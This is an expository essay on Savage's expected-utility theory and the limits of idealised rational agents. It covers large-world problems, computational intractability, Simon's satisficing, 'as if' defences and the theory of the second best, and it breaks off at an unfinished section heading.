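# Small Worlds, Large Worlds and the Dilemma of the Idealised Rational Agent

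## What the model of an ideally rational agent assumes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. The standard model describes an ideally rational agent, which has a complete list of the ways the world might be, knows what each of its options would bring about in each of them, and picks the option with the best prospects overall. No real agent can meet this standard outside a toy problem, and decision theorists disagree about what to do with such a model.

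The best-known version comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He presented it as a highly idealised theory of a rational person, with two uses. Psychologists could use it to predict what people will do, though Savage thought it crude for that purpose. People could also use it as they use logic, to check their choices for consistency and resolve any conflict with the theory. Savage cared mostly about the second use.

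### Savage's omelet

Savage explained the parts of the model with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl when a cook takes over. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl and will go to waste unless it is used in this omelet. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to check it, or throw it away unopened.

The sixth egg is either good or rotten, and these are the two *states* of the problem. Savage defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the cook. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act. The table shows Savage's example, with invented numbers in brackets for the calculation.

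| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (100) | no omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (95) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (75) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (78) | five-egg omelet (80) |

To decide using this table, the cook needs probabilities and utilities. For Savage, *probability* is a particular person's degree of confidence, which shows in how that person bets. If someone who will win a dollar for picking a good egg chooses the brown egg over the white one, she thinks the brown one is more likely to be good.

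*Utility* is a number for how much the person wants a consequence, and gambles give it an exact meaning. If the best consequence in the table is set at 100 and the worst at 0, a utility of 95 for the six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash means that the cook is indifferent between having that consequence for certain and taking a gamble with a 95% chance of the plain six-egg omelet and a 5% chance of no omelet. The 0 and the 100 are conventions, like the zero and the degree on a thermometer. Any other pair of numbers would rank the acts the same way, as long as the better consequence still had the higher number.

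The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences, with each one weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it. Suppose the cook is 90% sure that the egg is good:

- Bowl: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90
- Saucer: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93
- Throw away: 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 80 = 78.2

So the cook should break the egg into a saucer. With these utilities, breaking it into the bowl is best only if the cook is more than 93.75% sure the egg is good, and throwing it away is best only if the cook is less than about 23% sure.

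### From preferences to numbers

Savage uses a *representation theorem* to argue for averaging utilities like this rather than, say, always guarding against the worst case. He starts with only a person's preferences between acts and sets out seven postulates for those preferences to meet.

The first assumption is that the person can compare any two acts (indifference is allowed) and that the comparisons never run in a circle. The second comes from Savage's sure-thing principle. A businessman is deciding whether to buy a property just before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. In the formal version, when two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them.

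Most of the other postulates are milder. Learning which event has occurred does not reverse a preference between two consequences, the size of a prize does not affect which event the person would rather bet on, and the person is not indifferent to everything. The sixth postulate is more technical. It implies that the person can divide the world into events as improbable as one likes, which is impossible with a finite list of states. To apply the theorem to the omelet example, one would have to combine its two states with something like the results of an endless run of coin tosses. The seventh postulate extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

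Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, there is exactly one set of probabilities and one scale of utility (apart from the choice of zero and unit) on which that person prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher. Suppes explains the purpose of the axioms in much the same way in *The Measurement of Belief*, writing that anyone who satisfies them "will be maximizing expected utility". In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) describe the theorem as the goal and culmination of Savage's enterprise.

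The theorem establishes that one can describe someone who satisfies the postulates as maximising expected utility, even if that person never calculates it. This gives defenders of the model a decent reply to the complaint that real people don't do such calculations, since a cook with the right habits could satisfy every postulate without doing any.

But the reply is limited, because the theory requires a very large number of preferences. Savage's acts are *arbitrary* functions from states to consequences, so one of them gives the cook a perfect six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys everything if it is good. The cook could never perform that act but must still rank it. The postulates also imply that a person can determine the probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any degree of accuracy, though Savage said that he could do this only roughly.

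When Savage caught himself violating the postulates by preferring one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt the same discomfort as when he found that he believed a contradiction. On reflection, one of the three preferences always disappeared. But he admitted that he had no real refutation for someone who said that the postulates offended their personal taste.

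### A chain of decisions as one choice

The omelet table seems to have too few states even for making an omelet, since the cook may not know, for instance, whether one rotten egg really spoils the other five. Savage's remedy is to add states. Two conditions of the egg, combined with two answers to the question of whether it spoils the others, make four. He thought this would work in every case. It does turn ignorance about what an act would lead to into ignorance about which state obtains, but it makes the list of states longer.

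Another complaint is that decisions lead to further decisions. If the bowl is ruined, the cook has to find some other breakfast. Savage's remedy is to split the acts. Breaking the egg into the bowl becomes several acts. In one, the cook makes toast if the egg turns out to be rotten, and in another, the whole family goes out to eat instead. Each is a *policy*, a complete plan that fixes in advance what the agent will do after anything it might observe. In Savage's theory, the agent chooses one policy, once, and has no further decisions to make.

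The cook can break the egg into a saucer and look at it before deciding whether to add it to the bowl. The egg may be good or rotten, and the cook can add it or not in either case, so there are four policies: always add it, never add it, add it only if it is good, and add it only if it is rotten. Choosing the third policy before looking is equivalent to waiting to see the egg and then doing the sensible thing, which is why the theory does not need to refer explicitly to time.

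Savage summed up this way of thinking with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the principle would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in light of every state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability. He thought that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. He still kept the principle for use in artificially reduced problems, which he called small worlds.

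### How the lists grow

The omelet problem has six consequences and two states. An act can assign any of the six consequences to each state, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible acts, of which the cook can perform only three. Adding the culinary question raises the number of states to four, and the same six consequences then give 6⁴ = 1,296 acts. If the cook is unsure about each egg in a box of a dozen, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, as Savage worked out. Six consequences then give 6⁴⁰⁹⁶ acts, a number with 3,188 digits.

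The problem gets worse when an agent acts more than once. Suppose it acts T times, choosing between two actions at each step and making one of two possible observations between steps. A policy specifies an action for the first step, for each of the two possible observations before the second, for each of the four possible sequences of observations before the third, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... = 2^T − 1 decision points with two possible actions at each, and therefore 2^(2^T − 1) policies. Amato (2024) gives the general formula for any number of actions and observations in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style survey of how teams of artificial agents learn.

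| Steps (T) | Decision points in one policy | Number of policies | Decision points in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 341 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 349,525 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | a number with over 315,000 digits | about 370 billion |

The last column reflects a much better way to find the best policy than listing them all. One draws the problem as a decision tree, with a branch for every action the agent might take and every observation that might follow, and works backward from the end. As Huntley and Troffaes describe it in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011), one calculates the expected utility of each option at each final decision point, keeps the best option, and replaces the decision point with that option's expected utility. The decision points one step earlier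 are then the final ones, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the start. For five steps, this takes 341 small comparisons instead of a search through two billion policies.

This is a huge reduction, but the tree still grows exponentially. It has more decision points than any single policy, because a policy settles the agent's own past actions, while the tree has to include the actions the agent might have taken instead. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis show in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) that the number of possible histories is multiplied before each new step by the number of actions times the number of observations. (POMDPs are planning problems in which the agent sees the state of the world only through partial observations.) In the example, that is a factor of four per step, which brings the tree to about 370 billion decision points by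 step 20. The method also assumes that the agent already has a probability for every observation at every branch.

More sophisticated algorithms exist, and Amato notes that the formal measures of difficulty describe the worst case, where finding the best policy for a problem of this kind takes effort essentially exponential in the actions and observations. He adds that most real-world problems are intractable to solve optimally anyway.

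### Listing the possibilities and computing the best act

The model requires the agent to list the possibilities and to compute which act is best given that list. Either task can be hard when the other is easy, but the two are easily confused because a long list usually means a long computation.

If the agent can see the true state of the world at every step, a policy needs only one action per state, with no memory of what came before. The time it takes to find the best policy then grows only as a polynomial in the size of the system, as Amato notes. The computation is therefore manageable relative to the list of states, but the list itself may be too long or incomplete. Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world are enough for more than a billion states, and no amount of computing will supply a possibility that the agent left out. Savage's trick of adding states for the culinary question works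 only if the cook has thought of the question.

A bet on the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is the opposite case. Listing the candidates is trivial, because there are only ten, and all the difficulty lies in working out which one is right. Savage included the decimal expansion of π among his examples of things a person might be uncertain about, but called it slightly anomalous, because a person could in principle find out whatever he does not know about π "by logic alone".

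The ten-thousandth digit of π is the same in every logically possible state of the world. A bet that the digit is 7 therefore pays out in every state or in none, so an agent that meets Savage's postulates must give it probability one or zero, whichever is correct. The agent cannot give the sensible answer of 10%. Savage accepted this, writing in a footnote that his ideal person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, meaning one that a proof or calculation could settle. Elsewhere he observed that anyone who believed the axioms of mathematics and everything they imply would not need to study mathematics, and could state the ten-thousandth digit on demand.

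This assumption, called *logical omniscience*, is that the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the difficulty is entirely general, since the postulates require a person to act on all the implications of everything he knows, even where working one of them out would cost more than the prize at stake. Later writers asked whether a theory of probability can make room for uncertainty about mathematics. Savage's own theory does not, and the defence that nobody needs to do sums does not help, because a cook with excellent habits still does not know the digit of π.

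No real agent can list every state and every policy in a real environment, work out everything that follows from its beliefs, and pick the best policy. A modeller who wants the theory to apply must therefore either model an environment small enough for a real agent to do this, or assume the agent has abilities that no real agent has.

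## The dilemma, and three ways a world can be too large

The choice between shrinking the environment and enlarging the agent creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the model as a guide to action. The argument has five steps:

1. The model yields advice only for an agent that has listed all the relevant states, acts and consequences and can find the best act.
2. Real environments are too large for real agents to do this.
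3. So the model fits only a reduced environment or an agent with enlarged abilities.
4. What is best there need not be best for a real agent in a real environment.
5. So the model's advice needs a further argument before it binds real agents.

The conclusion allows that the advice may still be right, and that the further argument may often be easy to supply. Defenders of the model mostly reply to step 4, for instance by arguing that even an unreachable ideal is worth approaching. Step 1 is close to a description of Savage's theory. Steps 2 and 3 are more complicated than they look, because an environment can be too large in several unrelated ways and a modeller can idealise both sides at once.

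### Herbert Simon's two options

The dilemma goes back to the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a puzzle from the 1930s. Milwaukee's school board and public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree about the aims, but they kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play. The economics books Simon had read implied that they should shift money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses. They couldn't, because nobody could say how much good a dollar did in either. One official saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place for children to play together with adult guidance.

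Simon generalised the complaint in 1955. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists the "severe demands" of the classical theory. The agent must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, so it must be able to specify every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for "unanticipated consequences". It must also rank all the outcomes consistently and know which outcome each option will lead to, or at least have definite probabilities for the outcomes. Simon wrote that there was a complete lack of evidence that people can or do perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He admitted to relying on "casual empiricism", and this was weak support for step 2, but better evidence came later.

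In the lecture, Simon said that researchers who had to give firms usable advice with desk calculators and early computers could look for "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or "satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world". He thought neither approach was better in general, and he called both satisficing, his word for settling for an option that is good enough. He called the same choice a "dilemma" in his 1976 article *From substantive to procedural rationality*.

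Simon's two options differ slightly from the two in step 3. A modeller wants a real environment, a real agent and the best act, but can have at most two of them. Simon's researchers had to keep the real agent, because an actual firm had to do the calculations, so they gave up either the real environment or the best act. A theorist without a client can give up the real agent and keep the real environment and the best act.

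Simon had worked on a simplified world himself. With three colleagues he devised a rule for how much a factory should produce when its sales fluctuate. The exact solution requires working backward through a tree of future decisions, which is usually far too much computation. They therefore assumed that costs rise with the square of the error. In the simplest version, with one period, a factory that stocks x units and faces an uncertain demand D has an expected cost of

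E[(x − D)²] = (x − E[D])² + Var(D).

The variance on the right does not depend on x, so the best stock is the average demand, E[D]. The rest of the probability distribution does not affect the decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit short costs $9, each unit left over costs $1, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Stocking 50 units, the average demand, is the best act in the simplified world, but here it costs $125 on average, compared with $45 for stocking 90. Simon was aware of this risk. He and his colleagues believed only that many real costs were close enough to quadratic, and he insisted that users justify the assumption in each case. Such a justification is the further argument that step 5 requires. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, warn that a model's rigour can hide the lack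 of such an argument.

### States nobody has listed

Savage's cook has listed two states of the sixth egg, good and rotten. But the egg could also be hard-boiled, in which case breaking it into the bowl produces neither a six-egg omelet nor a ruined one, and the table has no column for this case. The only problem is that the list of states is incomplete. The arithmetic is still trivial, and nobody is trying to predict what the cook will do.

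Never having thought of a hard-boiled egg is different from thinking one is very unlikely. A cook who gives it a probability of one in a thousand has a column for it and can include in her policy what to do if it happens, whereas a cook who has never thought of it cannot.

A model can also leave out options. Simon gave students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand, in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options in the problem and tried to invent safer ones. This seems sensible, but a model that fixes the options at the start cannot represent it.

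### Answers too costly to compute

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine every legal position, so no possibilities are left to list. They also determine whether White can force a win from a given position, whether Black can, or whether either side can force a draw. Forcing a win means having a strategy that wins *whatever* the opponent does, so the answer doesn't depend on the opponent's psychology. In principle, one could find it by working backward from the end of the game.

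In practice this is hopeless. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 32 million years. Simon also tried a more selective method, in which White looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks Black's possible replies, and tries another move if one of the replies spoils it. He tested it on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each. The method may miss the best move, but it often finds a good one.

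Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess*, "Difficulty in chess is computational difficulty." A player can examine a few variations in depth or many superficially, but neither approach comes close to exhausting the game tree. In 1976 Simon wrote that every good amateur played far better than any computer program. Programs now beat the best human players, but they do not exhaust the tree either, and nobody has worked out whether White can force a win from the opening position.

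Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, takes up Savage's proverb and calls a world small if it is "feasible" always to look before you leap. Whether chess is small by this definition depends on what "feasible" means. Chess is small if it means possible in principle, but enormous if it means possible for someone who has to move before the clock runs out. Writers who use "small" in these two senses can easily misunderstand each other.

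### A world that contains the reasoner

A problem can have a complete list and easy arithmetic and still leave the agent without a best act. Simon took his example from the nineteenth-century French economist Cournot. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and its price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If firm A expects firm B to produce 6 units, A earns the most by producing 3. If A expects B to produce 4, it should produce 4, and if it expects B to produce none, 6. But B's output depends on what B expects A to do, so A cannot tell which of these is best without an assumption about how B thinks.

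Cournot assumed that each firm treats the other's current output as fixed. If B starts at 6, A produces 3, B responds with 4.5, A with 3.75, and they approach 4 units each, with a profit of $16 apiece. At every step, though, each firm is wrong to treat the other's output as fixed. And if A discovers that B follows Cournot's rule, A should abandon the rule itself. By producing 6 units and sticking to that, A makes B settle for 3 and earns $18. If both firms do this, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

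Simon called this the "permanent and ineradicable scandal of economic theory". He thought game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, had only shown how deep the difficulty goes. Many game theorists would find this too harsh. If both firms produce 4 units, neither can do better by changing its output alone. Game theorists can derive this outcome by assuming that both firms reason perfectly, that both know this, that both know that they know it, and so on. But this gives the agents greater abilities, just as Cournot's assumption that the rival's output is fixed gives them a simpler environment.

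It may seem odd to call a market with two firms a large world. What makes it large is that a full description of B includes B's picture of A, which includes A's picture of B, and so on without end. The same thing can happen with no rival at all. An agent that wants to include its own future choices among the facts about the world has to predict the result of its own deliberation, and often the only way to do so is to finish deliberating. (Results in logic about self-reference put exact limits on some versions of this.)

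### Unknown probabilities are a separate problem

Probabilities can be unknown even in a very small world, although people often give this as the reason the model fails. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, some black and some white, in an unknown proportion, and someone can win $10 by guessing the colour of the next ball. There are two states and two acts, the calculations are trivial, and the colour of the ball doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational person must have one exact probability for black, but this disagreement has nothing to do with the size of the world.

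Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, separates three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's theory. Under *ambiguity*, an agent has no unique set of probabilities, as with the urn. Under *option uncertainty*, the agent does not know which consequence an act would have in a given state. Under *state space uncertainty*, the agent's list of states is incomplete, as with the hard-boiled egg. None of the three covers chess, where the rules fully specify the game and the only difficulty is computation.

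A remedy for ambiguity also doesn't make a large world smaller. Suppose an agent replaces its single probability for black with a range from 20% to 80%. It still needs a complete list of states, and it now has to do more computing because it must evaluate each act across the whole range.

| Problem | List of states complete? | Sums easy? | States independent of anyone's forecast of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
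| Egg that may be hard-boiled | no | yes | yes |
| Forced results in chess | yes | no | yes |
| Two rival firms | yes | yes | no |
| Urn with an unknown mix | yes | yes | yes |

Most real decisions are harder than the case in any single row of this table because they combine several of the problems. A company planning a new product faces events it has not thought of, more combinations of plans than it can evaluate, and competitors trying to guess what it will do.

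### Why computing is unlike sampling

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2019) argues against one reply to the chess problem, that an agent can treat an unfinished calculation like any other unknown, give the possible answers probabilities, and revise them as it learns more. The paper uses two puzzles that look alike. In each, a buyer must choose three of ten securities that pay either $1 or nothing.

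In one puzzle, each security has an even chance of paying. In each of 30 rounds, the buyer gets a signal about every security, and each signal is right 70% of the time. A security that pays will typically produce about 21 good signals and 9 bad ones. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the odds that it pays are (7/3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1. More signals reliably bring the buyer closer to the truth.

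In the other puzzle, each security corresponds to an object with a known value and weight. The security pays if its object belongs to the most valuable set that fits in a backpack with a weight limit of 265. (Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem.) The buyer has all the data from the start and is uncertain only about the result of a calculation. The obvious method is to keep adding the object with the most value per unit of weight. This gives five objects worth 322 and leaves 42 units of room, but the lightest remaining object weighs 43. The best set has three objects, which are worth 375 and weigh exactly 265.

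Bossaerts and colleagues imagine a buyer who fills the backpack at random, compares the result with the best one so far, and shifts each security's probability toward the winner's contents. After 30 rounds the probabilities are still swinging, and it is not clear which securities will pay. There are only 82 ways to fill the backpack, so a buyer who listed them all would finish in 82 steps. Bossaerts and colleagues put the random sampler's chance of finding the best set within 30 tries at about 5%, and say that a 95% chance takes about 400 tries. If each try has one chance in 82, as they also say, the correct figures are about 31% and 245 tries, which is still about three times as many steps as listing takes.

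The example is less damaging to Savage than it seems, because the swings come from the buyer's clumsy updating rule, which treats every comparison like another coin toss. Someone who has seen one full backpack beat another knows for certain that the loser is not the best set, so by Bayes' theorem the loser's probability of being best falls to zero and stays there. Bossaerts and colleagues concede that the rule does not use the true likelihoods, but reply that Savage lets people start with any beliefs they like. This reply does not help much, because Savage's ideal person is logically omniscient and, given the weights and values, would already know the best set.

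The contrast between the puzzles still holds despite this criticism. Each signal about a security adds a little evidence, and the evidence accumulates. A randomly filled backpack rules out any set worth less, but it gives little idea of where a better one might be. The buyer can learn more from a single step of reasoning than from many samples. If the buyer could fill the 42 spare units with part of the next object in order of value per weight, the contents would be worth 380.8, and no set of whole objects can beat that. So anyone who finds the set worth 375 can tell that it is within 2% of the best possible from one short calculation, which the sampling buyer never makes.

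Real people seem to reason rather than sample. In an earlier experiment, Murawski and Bossaerts gave participants several backpack problems with 10 to 12 objects and up to five minutes for each. Participants usually began by picking objects with a high value for their weight, and many later made changes that looked like a method for discarding whole groups of candidates at once. About 77% found the best set when the obvious method was enough, but only about 7% did on the hardest problems, even though people put more effort into these and rarely used up their time. This is much better evidence for step 2 than Simon had in 1955, because it shows that most people fail at some problems with only a dozen objects and no missing information.

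Bossaerts and colleagues also use these results against the defence that people need only choose *as if* they had done the sums. Someone whose choices always match the answers to a hard problem has in effect solved it, whether by calculation or by habit, so appealing to good habits does not remove the difficulty. This seems right for problems in general, but the formal results on difficulty mostly concern the worst cases. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about which cases people meet in ordinary life, though the few real-world problems researchers have examined were often hard. They add that for many problems even a near-optimal answer is too hard to find. The backpack problem is an exception, since known algorithms can get as close to the best value as one likes in a reasonable time.

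### Whether more computing power would help

Simon treated step 2 as a claim about how the complexity of the world compares with the modest capacities of the person in it, rather than about the world alone. A world's size therefore has to be measured relative to an agent. Noughts and crosses, for example, is a large world for a small child but a tiny one for a laptop. In 1955 Simon had gone further and suggested that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the agent, because the agent's limited speed and computing capacity constrain its choices just as outside obstacles do.

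If largeness is a relation between a world and an agent, the same world should be smaller for a more powerful agent. This is true up to a point when the difficulty is computation. Most people can't solve the backpack puzzle, but a computer can solve it almost instantly. In chess, however, Simon's estimate of 10²⁴ variations for sixteen moves implies about 32 options per move, so a computer would have to be about a thousand times faster to search exhaustively one move further for each player. Simon wrote that computers enlarge the range of problems people can solve optimally "a little bit". Given what has happened in chess, this now looks too pessimistic about finding good solutions, but it is still a fair description of exhaustive search.

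Faster computers help less when the list is incomplete, since the cook still has to crack the egg or talk to whoever boiled it. They also don't settle the contest between the two firms, because B can buy the same computer as A, so A then has a more sophisticated rival to predict.

The AI researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make a related claim, the *big world hypothesis*, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They reason, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, that more computing power also makes the world more complex. It lets sensors record the world in finer detail and puts more complex agents into the world, which other agents then have to simulate. A smartphone camera, for instance, can generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3.

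The point about other agents is the stronger of the two. Finer sensors produce more data, but much of it may be irrelevant to the decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella does not need the position of every raindrop. Other agents' reasoning is harder to ignore when they respond to what one does. Even so, the argument shows only that agents and their environments grow together, not that the environment always grows faster. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also considers the opposite prospect, that agents trained in good enough simulations could act well in the real world without further training.

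### Idealising both sides a little

Most working models combine a reduced environment with an enlarged agent, although step 3 presents these as alternatives. In Simon's example, someone selling a house must accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. Suppose one offer comes each day, every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller has four days.

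On the fourth day the seller must take whatever offer comes, which is $15,000 on average. So on the third day he should refuse anything below $15,000. That day's offer has a one-in-two chance of being higher, and averages $17,500 when it is, so reaching the third day is worth ½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250. This is the lowest price to accept on the second day. The same calculation gives about $16,950 for the first day. In general, the right minimum is what the seller can expect to get if he refuses and chooses optimally from then on.

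This seller doesn't know what tomorrow's offer will be, so he isn't omniscient, but he does know the exact probabilities of all the offers, which Simon pointed out takes "virtually complete information". The environment is simplified too, because nobody haggles and no buyer comes back with a better offer. So the "or" in step 3 has to allow for an idealised agent and a simplified environment together, and for degrees of each.

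That change does not justify the model's advice, because step 4 requires only that the model differ from reality in some way. Two partial idealisations can even make the further argument harder to supply, since it has to cover both of them and how they interact. If real offers never exceed $16,000, the seller who follows the calculation will refuse every offer on the first two days. That mistake could be costly if buyers never return but harmless if they do.

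Simon described a hierarchy of models, from very limited kinds of rationality to the "global" rationality of the classical theory. He did not think that any one degree of idealisation was correct, but he thought that a model higher up could sometimes help to judge the ones below it. He asked modellers to state which level they were using.

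## Whether the idealisation does harm

A model that no real agent fits can still be useful. It may predict what competent people do, give real agents something to aim for, or describe perfect rationality without guiding anyone's decisions. These are separate defences of the idealisation, and people who accept one often reject another.

### The expert billiard player

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the "as if" defence in 1953. He argued that a theorist can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming the player acts as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls and could solve them instantly, even though he does no such thing. Friedman reasoned that a player who could not reach much the same results by some method would not be an expert. Similarly, he argued that firms which stray far from maximising profit tend to go out of business.

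Friedman's argument is about success and Savage's theorem is about consistency, so the argument differs from the similar-sounding point made earlier, that a cook with the right habits could satisfy Savage's postulates without doing sums. A player who is certain that every ball drifts to the left, and aims accordingly, can have consistent preferences and never pot a ball. Practice and competition eliminate bad shots, and so eliminate inconsistency only where it causes them.

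Billiards is also unusually well suited to learning by practice. The table never changes, and a player takes thousands of shots and sees the result of each within seconds. Someone choosing a pension gets a few tries at most and may wait forty years for the result. So Friedman's argument is strong for decisions that people repeat often with quick feedback, and much weaker for other decisions.

The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend rational models of the mind in a similar way. A bird's wing is close to the best aerodynamic design although the bird knows no aerodynamics, and evolution or long learning could likewise have given people good behaviour without any calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that this confuses the method with the problem. Many rational models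 require people to solve problems that are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for them would also yield fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, an unconscious process or a neural network can't solve every case quickly either.

Evolution could get around this by storing the right answer to every situation in advance, but people constantly face situations that nobody has faced before. People could also use a rule of thumb, but it must differ from the model in infinitely many cases, since otherwise it would give a fast way to solve the hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the rule is then the correct theory of what people do. Friedman might not have minded, because he judged theories by their predictions, and a rule of thumb may agree with the model in the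 cases that matter. But an economist then has to check that the two agree for each kind of decision.

### Passing the work to evolution

Appealing to evolution may only move the hard problem elsewhere. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) describes evolution as a search for a decision-maker of a given type. Each action has a score in each situation, and the decision-maker's scores must reach a certain level, which can be the best possible or merely good enough.

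They studied three types of agent that decide quickly by design, namely toolboxes of simple rules, collections of specialised modules, and agents that weigh the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it. They proved that the search is NP-hard in all three cases by showing how to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into the search, so that a fast way to do the search would also solve that problem quickly. Finding a classical maximiser is easy by comparison, because one short program that tries every combination of action and situation will do, but this agent would take far too long to decide anything.

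These results concern worst cases and do not show that human evolution faced one. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" and tends to present tasks that creatures like us can solve. But anyone who relies on evolution to supply good choosers now has to explain why the search was feasible.

### Keeping a vast set of preferences consistent

The theorem does not require calculation, but checking preferences for consistency takes time and memory. A computer can easily check a short list of preferences for circles. It can also handle the enlarged omelet problem, whose 1,296 acts form about 362 million groups of three. With a dozen uncertain eggs, there are so many acts that nobody could store the preferences, let alone check them.

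An agent could avoid checking its preferences for consistency by deriving each one, when needed, from a single set of probabilities and utilities. The preferences would then be consistent automatically, but deriving them is the calculation that the "as if" defence was supposed to make unnecessary.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell whether a large set of them can all be true together. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that 140 logically independent claims allow 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, a number with 43 digits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.) Cleverer methods are often much faster than trying every combination, though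 none is known to be fast in every case.

The best reply for the "as if" defence is to limit the conditions it covers. Birds fly well in ordinary weather and badly in a hurricane, and van Rooij and colleagues suggest that people may likewise match a rational model under normal conditions but not under all conditions. To take an invented example, suppose a decision involves n facts, at most k of which interact, and a method for making it takes 2ᵏ × n steps. With 1,000 facts and k = 10, that is about a million steps. If all 1,000 facts interact, the number of steps has more than 300 digits. A theorist who can show that k is small in everyday life may therefore say that people there choose as if they had solved the general problem.

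This is a good defence of the model as a tool for prediction, but a weaker one of the model as a way to correct one's own choices, which was Savage's main purpose. A physicist can predict an expert billiards player's shots by solving equations, but telling a beginner to shoot as if he had solved them doesn't teach him how to hold the cue.

### When one more ideal condition makes things worse

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common way of linking ideal standards to real people is to say that people who cannot meet the ideal should come as close to it as they can. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but a reflective adult checks more of them than a small child does and seems more rational for it.

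The *theory of the second best*, a general result that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, casts doubt on this reasoning. An economy reaches its optimum only if it meets several conditions at once. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents it from meeting one of them, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. The same can be true of a single person.

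Suppose a builder's jobs cost her $100,000 on average, but she foresees only $80,000 of this because something she has never thought of always goes wrong. Customers' offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $60,000 and $140,000, and she cares only about her average profit. An ideal agent would count all the costs and accept any price above them. The builder instead demands 25% more than her estimate, a rule of thumb she can't justify. The table gives her average profit per offer, counting a refusal as zero.

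| | Foresees $80,000 of costs | Foresees all $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any price above her estimate | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Demands 25% more than her estimate | $10,000 | about $6,100 |

With both faults, the builder earns as much as the ideal agent, because her lowest price is the same $100,000. If she corrects only one fault, she earns less. A decision theorist who persuaded her to drop only the unjustified margin would cost her $2,500 per offer.

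A defender of the ideal can reply that the builder should notice her estimates run low and raise them. That is good advice if she has done enough similar jobs, but it amounts to correcting both faults together. The example also depends on two errors that cancel exactly. The theory of the second best shows only that meeting one more condition may do harm, not that it usually does.

Klein, Marx and Scheller provide some evidence that the harm can arise without such a coincidence. They modelled agents that bargain with one another repeatedly, and report that agents who maximise expected utility do worse than agents with some other strategies. They attribute this to feedback between an agent's actions and the quality of its beliefs. For instance, an agent who always does what looks best now may never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. A defender of the idealisation could answer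 that a real maximiser would count the value of learning, but this again requires the agent to meet several demanding conditions together.

### Approximations that are also out of reach

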